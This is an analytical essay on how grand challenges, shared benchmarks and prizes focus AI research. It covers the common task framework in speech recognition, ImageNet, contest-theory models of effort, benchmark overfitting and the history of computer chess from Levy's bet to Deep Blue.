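# Grand challenges, shared benchmarks and prizes as focusers of AI research effort

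## What focusing devices are and what it means to cross the human range

A focusing device is any prize, recurring contest, public benchmark or staged match that gives many researchers the same measurable target. AI research has relied on such devices for most of its history. Chess programs played human masters; DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered money for driverless vehicles that could cross a desert; biologists asked research groups to predict protein shapes; and a film-rental company paid for better recommendations. Several of the best-known advances in AI came on such tasks, and the people who run contests tend to credit the contests. That credit is hard to check because nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning how research on the same task would have gone without the device.

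### The human range and the time it takes to cross it

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human. The traversal time is the number of years AI takes to go from the bottom of that span to the top. Measuring it requires a scale that covers novices, champions and machines, such as the Elo rating in chess, which measures playing strength so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. In the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, so a player with a 200-point rating lead can expect to score roughly three-quarters of them.

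AI Impacts, a research project that gathers historical evidence for forecasts about AI, reported in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that the crossing took about 49 years. It took 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, as the human record. The Bernstein program, the first to play complete games, entered the range in 1957 at about 800. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 was above the range, with a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list.

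Both ends of that interval are uncertain. The 1957 rating comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in around 1950, which would lengthen the crossing to about 56 years. The end date depends largely on how one defines reaching the top of the human range. The crossing took 40 years if it ended in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But a player can win a match without being the stronger player overall, so AI Impacts uses ratings instead, which give a later end date.

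Forecasters care how long a crossing takes because it affects how much warning people get. If crossings usually take decades, then once AI reaches novice level at some kind of work, the people who do that work and the governments that regulate it have decades before it reaches the top of the human range. If crossings take a few years, novice-level performance is nearly the last warning they will get. The historical evidence is consistent with either. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for the board game Go and 3 for labelling images, although the image figure covers only the range from an untrained to a trained human, which may be narrower.

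We can date when AI crossed the human range on a task only if somebody kept scores, and people mostly keep scores where there is a contest, a rating list or a benchmark. The tasks we have evidence on are therefore not a random sample. If focusing devices speed up research, traversal times from chess or image labelling will be too short to use as estimates for work that nobody has turned into a contest.

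### Four kinds of device

Devices differ in who chooses the target and in how quickly researchers learn whether they are getting nearer to it.

| Device | Who sets the target | How often feedback comes | Who pays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | The sponsor, in advance | Seldom; sometimes only when an entrant claims the money | The sponsor pays the winner; entrants usually fund their own attempts | Somebody meets the goal, or the deadline passes |
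| Recurring blind assessment | Organisers, who pick fresh cases for each round | Once a round, typically every year or two | Funders support the organisers; grants or employers support the entrants | Organisers or funders stop, or the problem no longer separates the entrants |
| Standing benchmark with a leaderboard | Whoever builds the dataset, provided other researchers adopt it | Whenever a team runs the scoring | The builders pay for the data; users pay for their own computing | Scores approach the ceiling and researchers move on |
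| Staged match | The machine's developers, with the human opponent who agrees to play | One public result, after long private testing | Usually the developers or a sponsor who wants the publicity | The machine wins, or one side declines to play again |

An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever first meets a stated goal, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess who will succeed. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, give the British Longitude Prize of 1714 as an early example. It was offered for a way to find a ship's east-west position at sea, and John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem after many established scientists had failed. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* describes a recent example, the Vesuvius Challenge of 2023. Its organisers released scans of a papyrus scroll carbonised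 by a volcano in 79 CE and offered over $1 million in prizes, with the grand prize for deciphering at least 85 percent of four passages. Three entrants won the grand prize by training machine learning programs to recover more than 2,000 Greek letters, about five percent of the scroll.

In a blind assessment, entrants submit their answers before the correct ones are public, and often before they are known. Johann Bernoulli ran something close to one in 1696, when he published a problem about the curve of fastest descent that he had already solved. He offered fame but no money, and received five correct solutions, one of them anonymous and probably Newton's. Modern blind assessments are also repeated. CASP, the protein-structure contest, has held a round every two years since 1994. Keeping the answers secret guards against what Stolovitzky and colleagues call the self-assessment trap, in which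 researchers who choose their own test data and measure of success tend, even unintentionally, to choose ones that make their method look good.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The best score so far is the "state of the art", and a leaderboard is the public ranking of entrants. Adoption matters as much as the data, because no single laboratory can decide what the others will measure themselves by, and many datasets never become anyone's target.

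A staged match attracts the most attention of these forms but produces the least information, because it consists of only a handful of games against one opponent. The 1997 match therefore left the question of ratings open. Real devices also mix these forms. The Netflix Prize, for instance, combined a leaderboard with a million-dollar prize for reaching a set goal.

### Where the common task framework came from

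Most AI benchmarks follow the common task framework, in which a referee compares all the entrants using shared data, one agreed score and a hidden test set. The framework grew out of a collapse in funding. *Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech researcher, traces this history to John R. Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 a committee under Pierce reported on machine translation, and the US government stopped funding that research. Three years later Pierce criticized speech recognition more bluntly in a letter to an acoustics journal, comparing the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote, complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and that nobody learned anything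 definite from the failures.

The letter did even more damage than the report. For about a decade, most American groups either left speech recognition or worked only on small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one known speaker. Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, was an exception. His group applied statistical methods to general dictation and compared rival algorithms on fixed training and test material, using a score that a computer calculated. This answered Pierce's complaint that the work yielded no clear knowledge, although one could still doubt that the approach would ever reach human performance.

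Charles Wayne brought the idea to DARPA when he started a new speech programme there, and he extended it from a comparison of algorithms inside one company to a competition among research groups. Liberman dates the programme to 1986. A biographical note in AI Magazine (2020) has Wayne's first term as a DARPA programme manager running from 1988 to 1992, so the exact start is uncertain. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, lists what the arrangement contained:

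- a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it, which the organisers worked out with researchers and published before anything else;
- automatic scoring software, which the US standards institute NIST wrote, maintained and released at the start;
- training data and practice test data, open to every team from the beginning;
- separate evaluation data, which the organisers held back for periodic public tests;
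- an obligation on each team to explain its methods to the sponsor and to the other teams when the results came out.

Many researchers disliked the official tests, which came about twice a year. Some said it was like being back in first grade, with constant tests on exactly what the teacher had assigned. The public scoring software changed their habits, because any team could run the program used in the official tests on the practice data whenever it liked. According to Liberman, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A researcher could alter one component, score the system, keep the change if the score improved, discard it if not, and quickly try another. Engineers call this hill climbing. It needs no theory of why a change helps, and it makes even very small gains worth having, because everybody can measure them and build on them.

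He reports that, over the long run, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off at a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. At ten percent a year, errors would halve in under seven years, even without a breakthrough. The hidden evaluation data made the reported gains more trustworthy. A team that tunes its system every hour against the same practice set may be overfitting, which means improving its score in ways that do not carry over to fresh examples. A test on material the team has never seen will expose some of that. Renaissance Philanthropy's recent account of the method lists four elements, which include a continuously updated leaderboard but no hidden test set, and that omission is a little worrying.

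Liberman gives the framework a great deal of credit for progress in speech recognition. He knows the history well, having taken part in DARPA's language programmes since the mid-1980s, but that involvement also means he is not a neutral witness. Comparing progress before and after the framework is a poor test of its effect, because the money returned together with the method, and computers were also getting faster and collections of recorded speech larger. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time. If so, the framework may have worked largely by persuading sponsors to pay for decades of research. It seems likely that it did more than attract money, since groups joined the evaluations without any DARPA funding, and in an abstract for the AAAS (2011) meeting Liberman suggested that the main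 effects may have been easier entry for newcomers and faster communication among scientists. But this evidence is testimony, and it doesn't measure how much the framework sped up progress.

Few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but a decade later most did. Church and Hestness think the field is better off for it, but worry that the literature is turning into a giant leaderboard on which numbers crowd out explanation. Raji and colleagues note that the benchmarking framework arose for narrow, practical tasks such as transcribing speech, and they object when researchers treat a score on one dataset as a measure of something as broad as "visual understanding".

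### ImageNet, a standing benchmark

Raji and colleagues are mainly referring there to ImageNet, a dataset that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released in 2009. It held 14 million photographs under nearly 22,000 labels. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, it attracted little notice, and the conference that accepted the paper put it in a poster session. Li turned to a contest to attract interest. The contest used a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, and entrants had to write programs that labelled photographs they had not been given before. Entries were usually scored by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the program's five best guesses.

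Eleven teams entered in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, and the winner barely improved on the previous year's result, so Li began to wonder whether the task was too hard. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units), and reached 85 percent accuracy, ten percentage points above the previous winner. Researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. The organisers held the last annual contest in 2017, when most entrants scored above 95 percent, but researchers kept using the dataset as a benchmark.

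### Three questions to keep apart

A sharp rise in scores after a contest begins can come about in three ways, and each calls for different evidence. People often cite ImageNet as proof that a good benchmark accelerates a field, and it might be, but the rise in scores alone doesn't establish this.

One possibility is that the device sped up real progress, so that machines could do something sooner than they otherwise would have. It is plausible that ImageNet did this, though more through its dataset than its contest. AlexNet differed little in design from networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s, but it was vastly larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters against 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. A network of that size needs an enormous number of labelled examples, which Li had supplied. A similar contest with only a few thousand pictures would presumably not have produced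 AlexNet. A firmer conclusion would require a comparison, either with similar tasks that had no device or with the trend before the device appeared.

The device may instead have only made existing progress visible. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, had been training neural networks for speech on graphics chips since 2009 and had told a large audience of researchers to buy the chips too, but most of the field was not persuaded. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) report a suggestion from colleagues that the community was slow to see the merit of such networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. They add that shared benchmarks have helped. On this view, the 2012 result revealed a capability that was already within reach. A sudden jump on a leaderboard need not reflect an equally sudden jump in capability, though a public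 demonstration also draws in people and money, which can produce real progress afterwards.

The remaining possibility is that somebody chose the task because it was about to be solved. A sponsor who wants a winner has good reason to pick a goal just beyond current systems, and that goal will then be reached quickly whether or not the prize helps. Li does not seem to have done this. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and many doubted that the algorithms of the day could use so much data. But the timing was lucky. Nvidia had opened its graphics chips to general programming only in 2006, and the same contest held five years earlier might have ended in 2007 without much progress. A second selection effect is that people remember the contests that succeeded. Historians of AI write about ImageNet because of what happened in 2012, and if the third round had gone like the second, few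 would now cite it as evidence.

The three answers affect forecasts differently. If focusing devices accelerate research, crossings are faster on contest tasks than elsewhere, and forecasts that apply the contest pace to other tasks should allow more time. If the devices mostly make progress visible, other tasks may be moving just as fast without being measured. If organisers pick tasks that are nearly solved, the time from the first contest to victory will look short even where the whole crossing, counted from the first beginner-level machine, was long.

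## What theory predicts about effort, speed and measured progress

Economists developed contest theory to study lobbying and lawsuits, where rivals spend money to win something and the losers don't recover what they spent. Applied to research, the theory gives a baseline for how much work a prize should attract, which helps show when researchers are doing more work than the money alone would explain.

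### How much effort a purse buys

In the simplest version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of what the entrants spend in total. An entrant that spends x, and whose rivals spend y in total, wins the purse V with probability x/(x + y), so its expected profit is Vx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If n equal entrants reason this way, y is (n − 1)x and each spends (n − 1)V/n².

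With a purse of $1 million and ten entrants, each entrant would spend $90,000, for a total of $900,000. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth $100,000, and so expects to come out $10,000 ahead. Two entrants would spend $250,000 each, half the purse in total, and a hundred would spend $9,900 each, or $990,000 in total. As the number of entrants grows, the total approaches the purse but never exceeds it. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón gives a more general formula in which entrants spend less when spending has a weaker effect on who wins. They should also spend less on an inducement prize that may go unclaimed, because a purse with only an even chance of being awarded is worth about half as much to them.

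On this theory, prize money alone should never draw out more research than the purse could have bought directly. If the teams in a contest such as DARPA's driverless races together spend several times the purse, something else must explain it. The winner usually gets more than the purse. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, mentions kudos and career advancement among researchers' reasons for entering, and a company may also expect later profits. If winning brings $9 million in jobs, contracts and publicity on top of a $1 million purse, the formula predicts that ten entrants will spend $9 million in total, because the prize is effectively worth $10 million. Benefits that go to everyone who takes part, such as experience for students, bring in more teams but give no team a reason to spend more.

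Entrants may also overrate their chances. Sekeris and a co-author (2025) studied Tullock contests in which players overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. Such overconfidence always increases the number of entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, more of it lowers effort.

Another explanation is that some entrants would have done the research anyway. A laboratory that was already going to spend $5 million on driverless cars may enter a race with the same car, and its $5 million is then counted as contest spending although the contest caused none of it. Total spending by entrants is therefore an upper limit on the effort that a prize added, and is probably well above the true amount where companies already want the technology.

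### When a crowd helps

Adding rivals makes each entrant less likely to win and so less willing to put in effort. Economists who studied research tournaments concluded that sponsors should restrict entry, in some models to two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, objected that the sponsor of a research contest usually wants one excellent answer and has little use for the others. A sales manager is better off with 101 good salespeople than with one excellent one and 100 poor ones, but someone looking for a new drug would prefer one excellent candidate to many good ones.

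Suppose nobody can tell how good an approach is without trying it, and each try costs $1,000. Every try is equally likely to turn out best, so an entrant's chance of winning is its share of all the tries, which is Tullock's rule again. For a purse of $1 million, two entrants will make 250 tries each and ten will make 90 each. Each entrant makes fewer tries, but the total rises from 500 to 900, and the best of 900 will probably beat the best of 500. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, the expected best result grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, so each doubling adds the same amount and adding more entrants soon brings little further improvement.

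In theory, a sponsor who cares only about the best entry should open the contest to anyone when the work is trial and error, or when entrants have to guess at the sponsor's taste. For routine engineering, where known expertise and effort determine the outcome, open entry helps only if entrants' expertise varies enough to make up for their lower effort. A sponsor who cares about the average entry should limit the number of entrants in all these cases. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found much the same pattern in 9,661 programming contests: extra rivals improved the winning result on uncertain problems and worsened it on routine ones.

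For AI, this suggests that a large public contest is most useful while nobody knows which method will work, as in image recognition before 2012. But the argument requires the attempts to be independent. If most teams on a leaderboard start from the current leader's published method, a hundred entrants may amount to only a handful of different attempts.

### A worked example of a crossing

How much a challenge, benchmark or prize shortens the time AI takes to cross the human range on a task depends on when it arrives and how much extra effort speeds up research. Suppose the crossing takes 100 units of useful research. These units measure research, not rating points, so a difficult stretch of the range contains more of them. At 2 units a year, the crossing takes 50 years. If a prize launches in year 30, with 60 units done, and research rises to 20 units a year, the remaining 40 units take two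 years and the crossing ends in year 32.

The device saved 18 years, and the traversal time is 32 years. Only 2 of those years came after the launch, so counting from the launch understates the time AI needed for the task by a factor of 16.

In general, if reaching the target would take T more years at the old pace and the prize multiplies the pace by k, the prize is won T/k years after launch and saves T − T/k years. Here T was 20 and k was 10, so the prize was won after 2 years and saved 18. But a prize that has no effect will also be won after 2 years if the sponsor launches it in year 48, when only 2 years of work remain at the old pace. The time from launch to victory therefore can't be used to calculate the time saved unless the pace before launch is also known.

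Ten times the research effort rarely makes progress ten times as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate an equation from growth economics in which a technology's growth rate is θA^(−β)I^λ, where A is the technology's current level, I is the research input and θ is a constant. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as the technology advances, which the 100 units already allow for. A λ below 1 means that people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another, so both figures are only illustrations. Tenfold effort gives about 2.5 times the speed if λ is 0.4 and about 1.4 times if it is 0.14.

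| Case | Useful units a year after launch | Crossing ends | Years saved | Clock from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 2 | Year 50 | 0 | None |
| Launch in year 30, tenfold effort, no duplication | 20 | Year 32 | 18 | 2 years |
| Launch in year 30, tenfold effort, λ = 0.4 | 5.0 | Year 38 | 12 | 8 years |
| Launch in year 30, tenfold effort, λ = 0.14 | 2.8 | Year 44.5 | 5.5 | 14.5 years |
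| Launch in year 0, tenfold effort, no duplication | 20 | Year 5 | 45 | 5 years |
| Launch in year 45, tenfold effort, no duplication | 20 | Year 45.5 | 4.5 | 6 months |
| Launch in year 48, no extra effort | 2 | Year 50 | 0 | 2 years |

Launching a device early saves the most time, but the wait between launch and win is longer than for a late launch. Ranking devices by how quickly somebody won would therefore favour those launched when there was little time left to save. The table also shows how much the results depend on λ, which is very hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate it from 66 years of data for the whole US economy, and could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth. The number of researchers and productivity had risen together so steadily that the data could not separate one influence from another. For a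 single AI task with a few years of scores, any estimate of λ is close to a guess.

### Where the extra effort comes from

In the first launch case above, the device added 18 units of research a year. If those units come from hobbyists or students who would otherwise have done no research, the 18 years saved are a clear gain. If they come from nine other tasks that had each been getting 2 units a year, those tasks make no progress for two years, and the combined 18 years of delay cancel the gain. With λ at 0.4 the trade is much worse, because the nine tasks each make no progress for about eight years, a total delay of some 72 years for 12 years saved. A sponsor might still accept this for an important enough task, but a study that measures only the contest's own task will count all the years saved as acceleration.

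Corchón describes how people choose between entering a contest and doing other productive work. In the simplest case, they keep entering until the expected profit, V/n² for a purse of V and n entrants, falls to what they could have earned elsewhere. If the alternative is worth $10,000, a purse of $1 million attracts ten entrants and a purse of $4 million attracts twenty. Each of the extra ten gives up work worth $10,000 to them, but the research they drop could be worth far more to everybody else, or nothing.

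Researchers moving from one problem to another can look like growth in research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could measure chess engine research narrowly, by counting people on the leading engine projects, or broadly, by counting everyone worldwide who works on game-playing programs. A chess prize that only drew programmers away from other games would raise the narrow count and leave the broad one unchanged. The narrow count also tends to grow faster in a young field because it starts from a lower base.

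Effort can shift within a single laboratory too. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models a benchmark as an incentive scheme in which a designer sets the weight of each test item and a laboratory then decides what to work on. In the one-item case the best weight is wx/(x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the noise in the score, and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. Noisy items should count for less, because a cautious laboratory won't put much effort into a score that may not move. Most benchmarks average their items. Haupt and colleagues found that training on worked examples was the most efficient way to improve about half of the items in a standard set of language-model tests, while more general pretraining was the most efficient for only 14 percent. A plain average would therefore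 push laboratories towards the items they can improve with worked examples, regardless of those items' value to society. These estimates come from one family of small models and may not hold for large ones.

Benchmarks also influence which methods attract further work. The SuperGLUE benchmark has eight language tasks, which gives 70 possible sets of four. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked more than 55 models on each set and found that six different models could come first. Researchers then follow up the winner, tune it and adapt it to new problems, so its lead grows. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same time, computing and talent would have produced with a different class of models, which the leaderboard cannot show.

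Developers competing on a shared target may still build different things. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model a leaderboard as a contest over several abilities at once, such as coding and creative writing. In their model, developers that find the same things easy end up with similar models, but those with different strengths may keep specialising. In data from LM Arena, a site that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, developers improved most where they trailed. An extra 10 points behind the leader in a category was associated with 4.8 points of extra improvement at the next release. Some developers nonetheless kept the same relative strengths throughout, so any convergence caused by the shared ranking was incomplete. Raman and colleagues say their data cannot establish whether the ranking caused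 the catching up.

### When the score and the progress part company

The traversal example assumed that all the research went into real ability. But a contest that pays for a score on a fixed dataset also rewards overfitting. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues this about machine-learning contests, where entrants can make many submissions and keep whichever settings happen to score best. The host can't practically check thousands of entries for overfitting. If half of the 20 units a year went into such tuning, and it raised the score as much as real work did, the leaderboard would show the crossing finished in year 32, two years before it was really finished in year 34.

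Scores can also understate progress. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, argues that researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the state of the art, because a new record is enough to publish. His example is batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network that makes training faster and more stable. He considers it a large advance because removing it from later systems would make them much worse, even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent. If its inventors stopped once they had the record, the rest of the benefit appeared gradually in other people's results, so the benchmark showed a series of small gains instead of one large one. Greenblatt therefore warns against inferring from smooth benchmark curves that future AI progress will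 be smooth, since far more money will be at stake and researchers may have different incentives.

Commenters on the post argued that small steps are to be expected whatever researchers want, because an error rate near zero has little room to fall and some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the dataset's labels. Commenters also said that most progress in vision was by then happening away from ImageNet. One accepted that the incentive adds points to the curve but doubted that it prevents jumps. Another expected much the same incentives before any very powerful AI arrived, with many people working hard for tiny gains on a fairly mature technology. On that view, large jumps come at the beginning of a technology, as with the first aeroplanes.

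Greenblatt called his claim likely and his post quick, and a single paper's result is weak evidence for the claim. He also names residual networks, which let signals skip layers, as an exception, since they seem to have beaten the previous record by a wide margin. Some smoothing would happen even if nobody held back. Raman and colleagues found that on LM Arena, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth by 66 percent. With so many models close to the top, the next record is likely to be only slightly better than the last.

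Still, the incentive Greenblatt describes fits contest theory, in which an entrant gains from being ahead but gains little from extending the lead. The incentive should be strongest on a public leaderboard, where everybody knows the score to beat. In a blind assessment such as CASP, entrants can't see their rivals' scores until the assessment ends, so stopping just above the old record is risky. Other things being equal, jumps should be larger there.

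### Choosing a target

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, arrived at his rules for prizes by way of a contest he thought badly designed. The Loebner Prize was an annual competition based on Alan Turing's test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that it had no clear purpose and didn't suit the technology of the time. He later proposed five principles for a useful inducement prize, which Cohn sets out:

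- the sponsor makes the award only when somebody has earned it, and not automatically every year;
- the judges may follow the spirit of the rules over the letter;
- the public can inspect the results, so that others can check and repeat them;
- the winner has to meet an absolute standard, and being the best entrant is not enough;
- the goal lies beyond the current state of the art, but not impossibly far beyond it.

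Shieber adds that a numerical target needs headroom, meaning that a system that reaches it should really perform at human level. A speech recogniser may score within a few percentage points of people on one test and still fail to understand speech elsewhere.

Several of these principles address problems that the theory reveals. Judges who can apply the spirit of the rules can refuse a program that merely exploits the test. An absolute standard gives entrants a reason to go well past the previous record, but no reason to go past the standard itself. Shieber also opposes the regular "bake-offs" that funding agencies run among the teams they support, because he thinks they reduce the variety of approaches and discourage ambitious ones. Speech recognition is a possible counterexample, because its error rates fell for decades while the field held regular tests. Shieber's view and this history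 may be compatible, because frequent tests suit a field that is refining a working method, while a distant goal suits one that still needs a new idea. None of the five principles covers where the entrants' effort comes from.

The fifth is the hardest to apply. Shieber told Science (2015) that too distant a goal would be like "setting an X prize for space flight in da Vinci's era". Cohn also says that contest tasks should be at the cutting edge, where the best systems can at least partly succeed. This is sensible advice for a sponsor, but it selects tasks that are already within partial reach, which makes contest tasks look quick to solve. This selection effect can be large.

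If many tasks are spread evenly along the 100-unit range and all advance at 2 units a year, they have 25 years left on average. If a sponsor picks only tasks with 10 units or fewer to go, those tasks have two and a half years left on average, and all of them will be finished within five years even if the prize does nothing. Anyone who compared the contest tasks with the others would then conclude that prizes are very effective.

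Comparing the pace of progress before and after a prize's launch helps to show whether the prize made a difference. Progress should speed up if the prize multiplied effort, but not if it merely arrived late in work already under way. Even a speed-up is not conclusive, because a sponsor who follows the field closely may announce the prize just as a new method or a cheaper chip brings the goal within reach, in which case progress would have sped up without it.

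## Chess and Go matches between people and machines

Checking whether the pace of progress changed after a contest began requires a long record, and chess has one of the longest in AI. People have been estimating the strength of chess programs since 1957. Since then, computer chess has had a famous bet, a yearly tournament, a prize in stages and a match against the world champion. Go has a patchier record, but it had a prize of more than a million dollars that nobody won.

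### Levy's bet and the tournaments

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), Levy bet £500 that none would, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy was earning £895 a year. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), others joined in until the stakes against him reached £1,250. Michie doubled his share in about 1974, with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop.

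Levy defended the bet in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, the leading program of the day, which ran on a mainframe in Minneapolis. The program was dangerous over the next few moves but could not search beyond them, so Levy guarded against short tactical tricks and made quiet moves with longer-term aims. He drew the first game after nearly losing it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and lost. He won the fifth game and the match, 3½–1½.

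He then continued to invite challenges from computers. He won a second bet, for $1,000, by beating the world computer champion, Cray Blitz. Afterwards he put up $1,000 towards a $5,000 prize for the first program to beat him in a match, and the magazine Omni added the rest. In 1989 Deep Thought, built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

Sums like these could not have paid for much programming, so any effect of the bet must have come through publicity. Levy gives more credit to the tournaments. Monty Newborn and Ben Mittman ran a computer chess championship every year from 1970, and a world championship followed in 1974, which the Soviet program Kaissa won. Programmers talked while their machines played and learned each other's methods. Levy calls this the main factor in the steady yearly improvement. He is not a neutral witness, since he directed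 tournaments and made a career in computer chess, and Newborn was interviewing him. But his explanation is plausible, and it resembles Liberman's suggestion that faster communication among speech recognition researchers may have mattered more than the scores.

### The Fredkin Prize and Deep Blue

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Smaller awards went to the first machine of master strength and the first of international master strength. The second of these was worth $10,000, and according to the Chess Programming Wiki, the five students behind Deep Thought received it in 1989. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* reports that the program had tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters at the 1988 Fredkin Masters Open, a tournament named after the prize.

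There is some evidence that the prize influenced people. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says that Feng-hsiung Hsu, the student who designed Deep Thought's chips, set out to win it once he had started building chess machines. IBM hired him and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989, and they went on to build Deep Blue. But the $100,000 prize cannot explain IBM's involvement, because the company spent millions. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* says that IBM wanted the recognition that would come from beating the champion, and that this goal had begun to look reachable in 1989, when machines beat two respected grandmasters. In contest theory terms, the publicity was worth far more to IBM than the prize money. IBM also joined late, when machines had already passed most of the range of human chess skill.

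Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 surprised experts. In 1984, a panel at a computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the best human player. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits he told his AI students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two fast games in 1989. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Plaat, 1997) describes the first full match, played in February 1996 for a $500,000 purse. Kasparov lost the opening game but won the match 4–2. IBM then heavily upgraded Deep Blue, which won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Hsu, Campbell and their colleague Joseph Hoane split the Fredkin Prize, the Los Angeles Times reported that July in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

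Chance alone can decide a six-game match. Two exactly equal players who draw 40 percent of their games will each win such a match about 40 percent of the time. Under the Elo formula, Deep Blue's score corresponds to a lead of only 58 points. Over the two matches, Kasparov scored 6½ to the machine's 5½, although the machine had changed somewhat between them. A player's choices can also distort the score. Levy's score corresponds to a lead of about 150 points, but he thought the true gap was at least 200 because he had needlessly lost the fourth game by experimenting.

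### The rating record

Good ratings for chess programs cover only the later half of the period.

| Year | Machine | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein program | About 800 | A diagram that gives no source |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Roughly 2000 to 2170 | Levy's judgement after playing it |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | None | It played too few games |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish rating list |
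| 2017 | AlphaZero | Just under 3500 | A small graph from its developers |
| 2020 | Best program on the list | 3558 | Swedish rating list |

The Swedish Chess Computer Association runs thousands of games between chess programs on standard hardware. Its rating list is the best available evidence, but most people use it secondhand. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes its figures up to 2019 from Chess.com, transcribed from a video. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used Wikipedia's copy of the list without checking it.

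AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the performance of chess programs, measuring each jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. It found none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years and stood out only because progress around it was so regular. Part of that jump came from testers moving some programs to faster computers at about the time a much stronger version of Rybka appeared. The average program on the list gained 120 points.

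Nothing in those years, including Deep Blue, produced a visible break in the progress of ordinary chess software, though the regularity of that progress doesn't show what caused it. Deep Blue was never on the list, and IBM took it apart after the match.

### Contests or faster computers?

The main rival explanation for the steady climb is that computers kept getting faster, and the way chess programs work makes this very plausible. A program uses a procedure called minimax, in which it looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position, and assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's possible replies lead to positions worth +3 and −2 to White. After the second, they lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the moves are worth −2 and 0, and White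 should play the second. Alpha–beta pruning saves much of this work. If the program already knows that the second move guarantees 0, it can reject the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, without examining any remaining replies.

Searching one move deeper takes a chess program roughly six times as much computing. In the 1970s the builder of Belle, a chess machine at Bell Laboratories, had versions that searched to different depths play each other. Each extra level of depth added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. If computing power grows exponentially, ratings should therefore rise at a roughly steady rate, with or without contests.

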